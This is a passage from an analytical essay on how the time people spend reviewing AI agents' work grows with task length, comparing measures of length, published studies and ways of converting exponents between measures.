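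The disagreement causes trouble when it grows with the size of the job. Suppose the second person also finds 4 items in the small job but 24 in the large one, because there is more to worry about in a long diff. Review time rises fivefold and the items rise sixfold, so the exponent is about 0.9, which makes review sublinear, whereas the first person's count made it superlinear.

Difficulty also affects how long each item takes to review. If one of the large job's 15 items is a design decision that takes 45 minutes to judge, and the rest take 5 minutes each, the review lasts 165 minutes instead of 125, even though the item count is the same.

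Even so, a list of items has an advantage over an estimate of difficulty because someone else can inspect it. A rating of "under 15 minutes" doesn't show what the rater overlooked. Two people with lists can compare them, see that one missed the rounding rule, and agree on a corrected count.

Anyone who uses a count of items should have two people separately count the items in a sample of short and long jobs, before either knows how long each review took. A counter who knows that a review took three hours will tend to find enough items to explain it. The report should give both counts for each job, since the gap between them shows how much the exponent could change.

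## What review time has been found to follow

To show how review time grows, a study must record the length of each piece of work, the minutes a person spent judging it, and the standard that person applied. Few studies record all three. Researchers studying professional work have recorded both human completion time and review time but published only the averages. Researchers studying code usually record when a team accepted a change, not how long anyone spent reading it.

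### Expert review beside human completion time

The most direct comparison comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Professionals needed 404 minutes on average to complete one of its 220 public tasks, and expert graders needed 109 minutes on average to judge the results, or about 27% as long. The professionals reported their own completion times, which other people in the same occupation checked. Software logged the grading times.

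Patwardhan and colleagues split the AI systems' success rates by task length, but not the review times, so their figures don't show how fast review time grows with task length. The published averages fit a growth exponent of 1, where graders always spend 27% of the completion time, but also an exponent of 0, where they spend 109 minutes on every task. A quarter of the tasks take a person less than about 2.4 hours, and a quarter take more than 10. At 27%, graders would need about 39 minutes for a 2.4-hour task and 2 hours 42 minutes for a 10-hour one.

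The ratio is uncertain because a table of task characteristics in the same paper gives a mean completion time of 9.49 hours, which would make review time only 19% of completion time.

The graders' job also differed from ordinary review. They ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, usually including a professional's, and wrote a justification. The 109-minute figure covers only the first time each expert graded a given task, so it includes reading the request and any reference files. Someone who had commissioned the work would already know much of that and would have only one deliverable to read. But a manager who has to sign a report may need to check every figure in it, which a grader can skip when picking the better of two.

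Even with nearly two hours of expert time, graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts the tasks on which graders had preferred a professional's work to GPT-5's, about 23% of the new ratings favoured GPT-5.

They also used the averages to work out when trying the AI first, and doing the job by hand if it fails, saves time. With review at 27% of completion time, the AI has to succeed on more than about 27% of tasks. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons and would have slowed the professionals down. GPT-5 won 39% and would have made them 1.12 times as fast. Newer systems succeed more often, so the saving should now be larger if review time hasn't changed.

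*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used times from experts who did the same 220 tasks with and without AI. After weighting by each occupation's share of the economy, the experts took about 23% less time with AI. The time with AI covers setup, writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting, so the result shows only that review took at most about 77% as long as unaided work, a limit well above the 27%.

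*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports much shorter review times, even though the work was much longer. Its 240 freelance projects, including games, building designs and data analysis, had taken people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Evaluators compared an AI's version with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. This took 11.4 minutes on average, less than 1% of the mean completion time. Again, the paper doesn't break down review times by project length.

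The freelance projects took people about 4.3 times as long as the GDPval tasks, but reviewing them took about a tenth as long. An exponent fitted to those two points would be about −1.5, which would absurdly imply that longer work is quicker to check. Different review standards explain much of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to take no more than 20 minutes and let them stop once they found a fatal flaw, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. In late 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects.

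Review time will therefore rise as agents improve, even if the projects stay the same length. If rejecting a bad deliverable takes 10 minutes and accepting a good one takes two hours, the average review lasts about 13 minutes when 2.5% of deliverables pass and 65 minutes when half do. A firm that upgrades its agents while giving them longer jobs could easily mistake the effect of better agents on review time for the effect of longer jobs.

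The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval, but two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. The 94.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well an 11-minute review separates good work from bad when some of it is good. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the deliverables become more complex, and suggest longer evaluations and more experienced evaluators as remedies.

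### How fast people can inspect code

Software engineers have studied inspection speed for decades, and they commonly advise reading no more than about 200 lines of code an hour. Kemerer and Paulk tested that rate in 2009 on records of programmers reviewing their own exercises. Those who kept to it found more than half of the defects in their code. In 2006, SmartBear, a company that sells review software, published a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco and advised teams to review 200 to 400 lines at a time and stay below about 500 lines an hour. Reviewers who read more at a time or went faster tended to find fewer defects per line.

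Estimating review time at a fixed 200 lines an hour assumes that it grows in proportion to the number of changed lines, so a 600-line change takes three hours. If reviewers instead spend one hour on that change, as they would on 200 lines, review time appears to hardly grow with length, but they miss more defects because they spend less time on each line.

Reviews of the two invented coding jobs ran at 144 lines an hour for the small job and 288 for the large one, so review time grew as about the 0.7 power of changed lines. In the reading-plus-checking model, the large job is quicker per line because it has fewer items to check per line. A reviewer who got tired and skimmed the second half would produce the same times, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

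Later research on size and review quality has produced mixed results. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises a study at Microsoft in which the share of useful review comments fell as a change touched more files. Another team examined two open-source projects and found that, in one of them, tasks that altered more code and more files received more changes as a result of review. Larger changes may well attract more corrections in total while a smaller share of the comments is useful. Neither result covers how long the reviews took.

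### Pull requests written by agents

GitHub has enough public agent-written code to compare with human work. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) matched 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 567 that the same developers made without it in the same projects.

| Measure | Agent-assisted | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines added | 48 | 24 |
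| Median lines deleted | 7 | 8 |
| Median files changed | 2 | 2 |
| Median words in the description | 355 | 56 |
| Share merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |

The agent-assisted changes added twice as many lines as the human ones and had descriptions six times as long. In the samples that Watanabe and colleagues classified by hand, 39.9% of the agent-assisted changes had more than one purpose, such as a new feature with its tests, compared with 12.2% of the human ones. Yet the difference in time to merge was not statistically significant, and Watanabe and colleagues concluded that the two kinds have similar review times.

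Time to merge runs from when a developer opens a pull request to when someone accepts it into the project, so it can include long periods when nobody is reviewing. A change opened at 5:50 pm on Friday and merged at 9:20 am on Monday has a merge time of over 63 hours, of which review may have taken ten minutes. If merge time were treated as review time, the 18% rise when added lines doubled would give an exponent of about 0.24, meaning that review time would hardly grow with changed lines.

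Merge time can also leave out some of the review. A developer who reads the agent's code before opening the pull request does much of the checking before merge time begins. If three colleagues each spend an hour reviewing the change at the same time, they do three hours of review in perhaps one hour of merge time.

Only merged changes have a merge time. Farrag cites two 2026 studies in which projects merged larger agent-written changes less often. If the large changes that do get merged are unusually clear, their merge times will make review time look less dependent on size than it is.

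In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects and found that 84% had no recorded human review. For 61.4% there was no recorded review at all, and for another 22.7% the only reviewers were AI agents. Every accepted pull request among them still has a time to merge.

The real share of unreviewed changes may be lower, because a maintainer can read a change and accept it without commenting. Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects and found that people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans', so the 84% is not evidence that people neglect agents' code in particular.

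The kind of human participation did differ between agent-written and human-written pull requests. Among the reviewed pull requests, people reviewed 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones without any AI involvement. About 26% of the comments people left on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A count of human comments therefore includes instructions to agents as well as assessments of the work.

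Such a count also can't measure how deeply anyone read. Duma and colleagues tried to separate brief approvals such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me") from substantive criticism, but merged the two categories because annotators disagreed so often. Farrag cites another study in which the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a person had written it. Duma and colleagues did not control for the size of the change, so their data don't show how size relates to review.

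Comparing bugs after acceptance better tests whether the reviews were good enough. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones in Python projects. Most differences in size, review and integration were small in practice, and the agents' changes were about as likely as the humans' to introduce bugs, or less likely. This gives some reassurance about accepting agents' code under existing review habits, but it doesn't show that those habits are thorough, since careless review of both kinds could give the same result.

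### What the diff leaves out

The number of changed lines understates how much a reviewer has to read when they must compare the change with code it does not touch. To measure how often this comes up in review, Farrag used a program to search 92,042 human comments on agent-written pull requests from 2,034 projects for the names of functions, files and other items that already existed outside the change. The names appeared in 6.5% of the comments.

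In one case an agent edited documentation about evaluating data, and a reviewer suggested highlighting a different function, in a file the agent had not touched. The reviewer could not have learned from the diff alone that the function existed.

The odds that a comment named outside code rose by a factor of 1.35 (interval 1.15 to 1.59) for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. If 6.5% of comments name outside code in one project, about 8.6% would in a project ten times as large. Most of the increase seems to occur below about 3,000 code files, and the estimate is imprecise above that. Comments on human-written changes showed a similar pattern. The 6.5% is probably too low, because the program misses many references and reviewers look up plenty of code they never mention.

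This is evidence of what reviewers draw on, but not of how long it takes them. A maintainer may remember the right function at once, while a newcomer might search for an hour. If a firm's longest jobs are also in its largest code bases, the time spent on surrounding code will look like an effect of longer diffs and raise the exponent relating review time to changed lines. Recording the project's file count with the size of each change would let an analyst separate the two effects.

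### Stepping in during a run

In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI grouped its researchers' coding-agent tasks by the estimated time a person would need. In the four-to-eight-hour group, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI also says that agents need significant steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks.

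Even careful readers can confuse one measure of length with another. Fortune (2026) described the same group as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but OpenAI was estimating how long a person would take, and agents usually take much less time. Under OpenAI's measure, agents may need help on jobs that take them an hour or two, rather than all day as Fortune's wording implies.

OpenAI published a second post in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex jobs on inference code, the software that runs finished models. How often a person must step in therefore probably depends on the kind of work as well as its human completion time.

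None of these figures measures review time. A person who intervenes changes the course of unfinished work, for instance by correcting a misunderstanding or granting access to a file, while a person who reviews at the end decides whether to accept the result. OpenAI counted the tasks in which someone intervened, not the minutes they spent, so a one-line correction counts the same as an afternoon of guidance.

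Leaving out the interventions can make human time seem to grow more slowly with task length than it does. In a hypothetical case, a researcher steers a four-hour task three times, for 10 minutes each, and then reviews it for 20 minutes. An eight-hour task needs six 10-minute interventions and a 25-minute review. The final review time grows with task length with an exponent of about 0.3, but the researcher's total time rises from 50 minutes to 85, an exponent of about 0.8. Someone who has steered a run also already knows the work, which may be why the final review is short.

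Checks during the run may save time later. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) describes long AI workflows in which human oversight often reduced unnecessary rework. Its main result is that the gaps between checks should never shrink as the work goes on. The paper derives this under stated assumptions and tests it on writing literature reviews and building websites. Checks would then be closest together at the start, where a mistake affects the most later work. The principle doesn't give the number of minutes of review a longer job needs.

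According to OpenAI's data, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human labour by mid-August. Even if the staff had done nothing but oversee agents, they could have spent only about 19 minutes on each hour of running time. They also had to plan research and judge experiments, so the real figure must be well below that.

### What the minutes buy

Review times are comparable only when the reviews are equally good, and people checking an agent's work often miss its errors. Participants in *From Review to Reuse* (2026) judged whether an AI agent had completed tasks such as adding rows to a spreadsheet. In one task, a CV gave a fictional place of residence, and the agent treated it as a real location in Europe.

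| How participants checked | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked at the output and the agent's workflow | 4 of 8 |
| Also compared sources, or reran part of the work | 17 of 23 |

The numbers are small, and because participants chose how to check, the more careful ones may also have been better at the task. Still, a firm that timed only people who glanced at the output would probably record short reviews and mostly wrong verdicts. An exponent fitted to those times would describe how skimming time grows with task length.

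Review can get faster without becoming less accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. When they reviewed a long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. They found errors faster with a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change, though they became more confident. A growth exponent measured with one display may therefore not hold for another.

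One way to control the standard of review is to time only the reviews that reached the right answer. *HANSEL* (2026), which tests a tool that links a web agent's answers to evidence, does this for 88 trials. Verification times differed significantly between tasks, and the tool shortened them. This method excludes slow wrong verdicts as well as quick ones, so the share of correct verdicts needs to be reported with the times.

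Those participants went straight to the outside websites in about 24% of their first moves and redid the task without relying on the agent's answer. For someone who checks this way, review time is close to human completion time and should grow in proportion to it. Reviewers who can confirm an answer from a single piece of evidence will take far less time on the same task.

The amount of material and the reward for accuracy also affect review time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people took longer to judge facts with every kind of AI assistance than without it. Search results on their own slowed them most, possibly because there was the most to read. A bonus for accuracy added about the same number of minutes whichever kind of assistance they saw. A fixed addition like this lowers the exponent. For example, adding 10 minutes to reviews of 10 and 20 minutes reduces the ratio between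 them from 2 to 1.5.

The analysis left out a few tasks that took longer than an hour. Dropping such outliers is reasonable when a person may have walked away from the screen, but the longest tasks probably account for a disproportionate share of the longest reviews. Removing those reviews, like setting a 20-minute limit on evaluations, makes review time look more sublinear in task length.

### Which measure suits which review

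Human completion time is the only measure that has been published alongside review times for experts judging finished professional work. A quarter of the completion time is a reasonable first guess at the review time for an outside expert who compares deliverables as GDPval's graders did. This guess is for a mix of tasks like GDPval's, and there is no evidence that it holds equally for a one-hour task and a hundred-hour one.

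For code, the number of changed lines is the best-supported measure, because researchers have related it to both inspection speed and defects found. The number of files touched and the size of the project are worth considering alongside it. Time to merge and the number of comments can't replace timing the reviewer.

No published study has found that review time rises or falls with the length of an action log. The detection results suggest that the number of requirements to cross-check is a better guide to review time than the number of steps to read, since participants who looked through the agent's workflow without comparing sources were right only half the time. Human completion time is the only measure with data on help given during a run, and those data count tasks instead of minutes.

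No published study appears to have recorded human completion time, output size, steps, items to check and review time for the same work, so nobody knows which of the four measures of length best predicts review time. OpenAI already has much of this data, since each GDPval task has a completion time, a logged grading time and deliverables whose words or cells someone could count. Publishing the 220 pairs of times would let researchers estimate the exponent directly, though only for experts seeing a task for the first time. Mazeika and colleagues could do the same for their 240 projects, but the 20-minute limit would hold down review times on the longest ones.

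## Converting a claim from one measure to another

Comparing two claims about review usually means converting one to the other's measure, unless a study has recorded every measure on the same work. Suppose a team finds that its review time grows as changed lines to the power 0.7, and a manager hears that agents can now take on jobs twice as long in human completion time. To estimate the effect on review time, the manager also needs to know how fast changed lines grow with human completion time.

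### The conversion rule

Let S be the size of the output and H the human completion time. The team's finding and the missing link are two power laws:

review time = k × S^b

S = m × H^a

Putting the second into the first gives

review time = k × (m × H^a)^b = (k × m^b) × H^(a × b)

The part in brackets is a constant, so review time grows as human completion time to the power ab. If changed lines grow as the 0.9 power of human completion time, as the human-written fixes in SWE-bench Verified suggest, the team's exponent of 0.7 becomes 0.63. Doubling human completion time then raises review time by about 55%.

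This assumes that human time affects review only by making the output bigger. Two diffs of the same length can differ in difficulty, and the one that took a person longer to write may well take longer to check. Adding this direct effect with a power c gives

review time = k × S^b × H^c

and the total exponent against human time is ab + c. Here b has to describe how review grows with size among jobs of equal human completion time. If the team fits review time against lines alone, its b already includes part of the effect of harder jobs, and adding c counts that part twice.

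### The invented jobs by each measure

With only two jobs, the exponent is the logarithm of the growth in review time divided by the logarithm of the growth in length. Review time for the invented coding jobs rises fivefold while human completion time rises eightfold, so the exponent is log 5 ÷ log 8, or 0.77.

| Measure of length | Growth from small job to large | Exponent of review time against this measure (b) | Exponent of this measure against human time (a) | a × b |
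|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | 8 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Changed lines | 10 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| Output tokens | 16 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| Steps | 4 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

All four exponents describe the same 25 and 125 minutes, and each converts to 0.77 against human time when multiplied by its own a.

When the wordier agent does the large job, the review takes 7 times as long as the small job's, and the diff is 20 times as long. The exponent of review time against human completion time rises from 0.77 to 0.94, while the exponent against changed lines falls from 0.70 to 0.65. A firm that tracks lines would conclude that its reviewers handle long work better, although they spend 50 minutes more on the same job.

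The padded version also makes it possible to separate b from c, which can't be done with the two original jobs alone. The padded and concise versions of the large job have the same human completion time, but the padded one has twice the lines and takes 40% longer to review, so b is about 0.49. The difference in lines then accounts for about a threefold rise in review time between the small and large jobs, and the rest of the fivefold rise gives a c of about 0.24. Before rounding, ab + c is 0.77 for the concise agent and 0.94 for the wordy one. To estimate both powers from real work, a team also needs some jobs with similar human completion times but different sizes.

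Using an exponent with the wrong measure can make the planned review time too short or too long. Suppose a team has measured an exponent of 0.58 for output tokens and then hears that its next jobs will take people eight times as long. It calculates 25 × 8^0.58 and plans for 84 minutes of review per job, but each review takes 125. A reviewer with six hours a day for checking would expect to finish four reviews but would finish fewer than three. If the team used the exponent for steps instead, it would plan for 280 minutes.

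### What scatter does to a conversion

The invented jobs lie exactly on a line because there are only two of them. In real data, jobs with the same human completion time have diffs of very different lengths, and the analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of completion time and diff length. The slope depends on which measure the analyst is predicting.

When a fitted line predicts log lines from log human time, its slope a is the correlation r times the standard deviation of log lines, divided by the standard deviation of log time. When it predicts log human time from log lines, the two standard deviations swap places. The two slopes multiply to r², so the reverse slope is r² ÷ a, which equals 1 ÷ a only when the correlation is perfect.

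With an a of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, the reverse slope is 0.25 ÷ 0.9, or 0.28, whereas inverting the exponent gives 1.11. For a diff ten times as long as another, the reverse slope predicts that a person would have needed about 1.9 times as long, while the inverted exponent predicts 13 times as long. The predictions differ because of scatter: many of the longest diffs come from ordinary jobs on which the agent happened to write a lot. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, since it is roughly what the rank correlation of 0.32 that Bai and colleagues found between rated time and total tokens would imply for lognormal data.

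Suppose review time is proportional to human completion time and lines have no separate effect. Converting this claim from hours to lines by dividing its exponent of 1 by a gives 1.11, which implies that review time grows faster than the number of lines. But fitting real review times against lines would give an exponent of 0.28. If reading the lines also takes time, the exponent is 0.28 plus the exponent on lines among tasks with the same human completion time.

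Multiplying exponents still works with scattered data if each exponent comes from a fit in the direction the conversion requires. To convert a claim about lines into one about human completion time, the analyst needs a fit that predicts lines from human completion time.

### Errors in the recorded length

Random error in recorded human times causes the same regression dilution as accidental variation in token counts. If 80% of the variance in the logarithm of measured length comes from real differences in length, a true exponent of 1.0 appears as 0.8. Random error in the review times makes the exponent less certain but does not bias it.

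According to METR's (2026) analysis of modelling assumptions, about 80% of single timed human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The standard deviations of these errors, in natural logarithms, are 0.78 and 1.05 respectively. Averaging n attempts divides the variance by n.

The table below applies those errors to an imaginary review study in which the true exponent is 1 and the true lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

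| True lengths of the tasks | Exponent found with estimated lengths | With one timed attempt per task | With three timed attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 hours | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 15 minutes to 16 hours | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 1 minute to 16 hours | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

A team that studies only jobs of two to eight hours, using guessed lengths, would conclude that review time hardly depends on length. The same guesses distort the result much less when the jobs cover a wide range of lengths. METR similarly argues that its doubling time can be trusted despite noisy human times because its tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length. Few review studies will cover such a wide range.

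If the size of the error is known, the analyst can correct the exponent by dividing it by the share of variance that is not due to error. This works tolerably when the share is 0.8. When it is 0.13, the division multiplies every other uncertainty in the exponent by about eight, and the team would do better to time more people.

Random error also tends to inflate the recorded times of the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to top the list if its recorded time came out too high. METR thinks the times for most of its longest tasks are probably overestimates for this reason. Reviewers would then seem to work through these tasks quickly for their length. Someone who looks only at the longest tasks could wrongly conclude that review takes less time relative to task length as tasks get longer.

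### Where a conversion fails

A conversion relies on the value of *a*, which holds only for the systems and jobs it was estimated from. Conversions most often fail when the data switch from one system to another partway through, which often happens because firms give their longest jobs to their newest systems.

For diffs, the change can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. If human-written lines grow as the 0.9 power of human completion time, they rise about 6.5-fold when that time rises eightfold. Suppose the short jobs went to a system like the lowest-ranked ones that Luo and colleagues tested, and the long jobs to one like the highest-ranked, whose diffs exceed the human size by more. Lines would then rise about 9.6-fold, and the exponent a would be 1.09. If review time is proportional to lines, it would grow less than proportionally to human completion time with one system, but more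 than proportionally across the two.

Running time changes even faster between models. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 with a simulated running time of roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The tasks were the same, so under a rule such as "ten minutes of review per hour of running", switching to the faster model would nearly halve the time allowed for checking them. If each model's running time is proportional to human time, and the large invented job goes to the faster model, running time rises only 4.3-fold between the jobs. Review time then appears to grow faster than running time, with an exponent of 1.11.

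The harness can also change the exponent when length is measured in steps. If the large job had run in a harness that packs two actions into each step, it would have taken 100 steps instead of 200. The step count would then only double between the jobs, and the exponent would be 2.3 instead of 1.16, even though the work and the 125 minutes would be the same.

Using data only from successful runs can understate how fast review time grows with task length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. The long jobs on which an agent succeeds are therefore mostly the easy ones for their length, and they may be easy to review as well. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour jobs and 20% of eight-hour jobs. Review takes 15 minutes for any half-hour job, one hour for an eight-hour job that succeeded and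 two hours for one that failed. Among successes, review time grows as human completion time to the power 0.5. Counting every job, the average eight-hour job takes 108 minutes to review and the exponent is 0.71. A firm needs the second exponent because its reviewers don't know beforehand which jobs succeeded.

According to METR, an AI system that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour. METR also says that converting a time horizon into a gain in research speed would require data on how much time people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand, from a source such as screen recordings.

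Bundling unrelated jobs distorts the measure of length. If an agent does eight unrelated jobs like the small one, review takes 8 × 25 minutes, or 200 minutes, compared with 125 minutes for the real 16-hour job. Someone who records the bundle as one 16-hour job will find an exponent of 1 and might blame the agent for the extra review time. Under METR's definition, the bundle is still a two-hour task, so review time rises eightfold while length does not change, and no exponent can describe the relation.

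Human completion times measured on different tasks may also fail to convert into one another. Naam extrapolates the best systems' horizon at 80% success to 26.7 hours on METR's scale for 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes for its own internal work. A constant ratio would leave an exponent unchanged, but Naam finds that the gap is widening. An exponent from benchmark jobs therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to a company's own jobs.

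Even with one system and one kind of job, an exponent can change with task length. This happens in the model that adds reading time to checking time if each eightfold rise in human completion time continues to bring ten times the lines and 3.75 times the items to check.

| Human completion time | Lines | Items to check | Review time | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 60 | 4 | 25 minutes | |
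| 16 hours | 600 | 15 | 2 hours 5 minutes | 0.77 |
| 128 hours | 6,000 | 56 | 13 hours | 0.88 |
| 1,024 hours | 60,000 | 211 | 101 hours | 0.98 |

Because lines grow faster than items, reading takes up a growing share of the review, so the exponent rises and passes 1 for still longer jobs. A claim that review time grows sublinearly, true up to 16 hours, would be false for a project of several thousand hours, even with the same reviewers and agent. This pattern depends on the invented growth rates, and the exponent would change differently if lines grew more slowly than items.

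### What a claim should state

A claim about review time and task length can be checked, or converted, if it gives five things.

1. The measure of length and its unit. "Hours" should come with whose hours they are, and "tokens" with which tokens.
2. The material the reviewer read, such as the diff, the diff with its tests, or the whole action log.
3. The standard of review, meaning what the reviewer was deciding and, if possible, how often the verdict was right.
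4. The range of lengths, with the number of jobs and how many of their lengths came from timing people.
5. The systems used, including the model, the reasoning setting and the harness, and whether the data include failed runs.

An invented example that meets the list is: "We studied 40 repairs to our billing program that took our own engineers between 30 minutes and 16 hours of elapsed time. The time a second engineer needed to read the diff and run the tests before release grew in proportion to human completion time raised to the power 0.8. One model made all the repairs we reviewed, in one harness, and we also timed the review of failed repairs." Another team could compare its own figures with this claim.

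### Four published claims

Newsroom America reports that, according to MIT Technology Review, people often misinterpret METR's chart because its measures are complex. For example, a headline in The Decoder, a technology news site, said Claude Opus 4.5 could tackle some tasks "lasting nearly five hours", which readers could take to mean the model's running time. Cotra described the same result as success around half the time on software tasks that would take a human software engineer about five hours. Cotra's description specifies the kind of task, the success rate and whose hours are counted, and it is not much longer.

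The Decoder's article reports that at 80% success the horizon drops to 27 minutes. If each review takes 27% of human completion time, as in GDPval, reviewing one attempt takes about 7 minutes for a 27-minute job and 78 minutes for a job of 4 hours 49 minutes, the horizon at 50% success. At those success rates, reviewers have to check 1.25 deliverables for every short one they accept and two for every long one, so review per accepted job rises from 9 minutes to 156. Review per accepted job therefore grows as human completion time to the power of 1.2, while review per attempt grows in proportion to completion time. These figures are loose, since METR's 95% interval for the longer horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

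*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) covers the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. It cites The Information for the findings that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The headline makes clear that the hours are human, which is the most important thing to get right, but it omits the success rate. METR's best-known horizons are for 50% success, and at that rate a model would fail about half of the week-long tasks.

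The estimated review time for a week-long task depends heavily on the exponent assumed for how review time grows with task length. Based on GDPval's averages of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to grade it, a 40-hour task would take nearly 11 hours to review if the exponent is 1, about 7 hours if it is 0.77, and 109 minutes if it is 0. The exponent also affects how quickly review time doubles. If firms hand over jobs as long as the horizon allows, review time per job doubles every 3.6 months at an exponent of 1 and every 4.7 months at 0.77.

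Those estimates also wrongly mix two kinds of human hour. GDPval's times come from professionals doing the work of their own occupation, while METR's come from people new to the project. On its own code, METR found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. At that ratio, a newcomer's week of work may take an insider two to eight hours. Review at 27% of the insider's time would take between about 35 minutes and a little over two hours. Eleven hours of review would be longer than the insider needs to do the job without AI.

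Claims about long autonomous runs usually leave out how long the task would take a person. Every, a newsletter about working with AI, advises readers to find their longest agent run and then extend it by giving the agent a goal. Its reason is that METR's work suggests duration is a good approximation of difficulty. But the duration METR uses is how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. By OpenAI's figures for OSWorld 2.0, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shortens runs on the same tasks by nearly half and improves the results. An agent can also run for a long time because it is repeating itself without making progress. The length of a run is still a fair record of how long someone has left an agent unsupervised, which may be all that Every's readers want to know.

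Latent.Space's newsletter *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measures length in tokens. It reports, after more than 20 billion tokens of use, that the model stays coherent over "billions" of them in a single agent thread. Suppose a thread uses one billion tokens. If that total includes context resent at every step, with an average of 200,000 tokens resent and 2,000 new ones added each time, the run has about 5,000 steps and a log of about 10 million tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading that log would take about 500 hours. If the model wrote all one billion tokens itself, the log would be 100 times longer and would take about 25 working years to read.

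Neither figure is an estimate of review time, since hardly anyone would read the log. The work that Latent.Space describes includes labelling data, training models, and deploying and debugging whole systems. A reviewer could check the labels by sampling, so they amount to many small tasks. For a deployed system, a reviewer would need to read the diff and test the behaviour, which might take a day or a month. To compare that review with any other, readers would need to know which tokens were counted, what the thread delivered, and how long a person would have needed to produce it.
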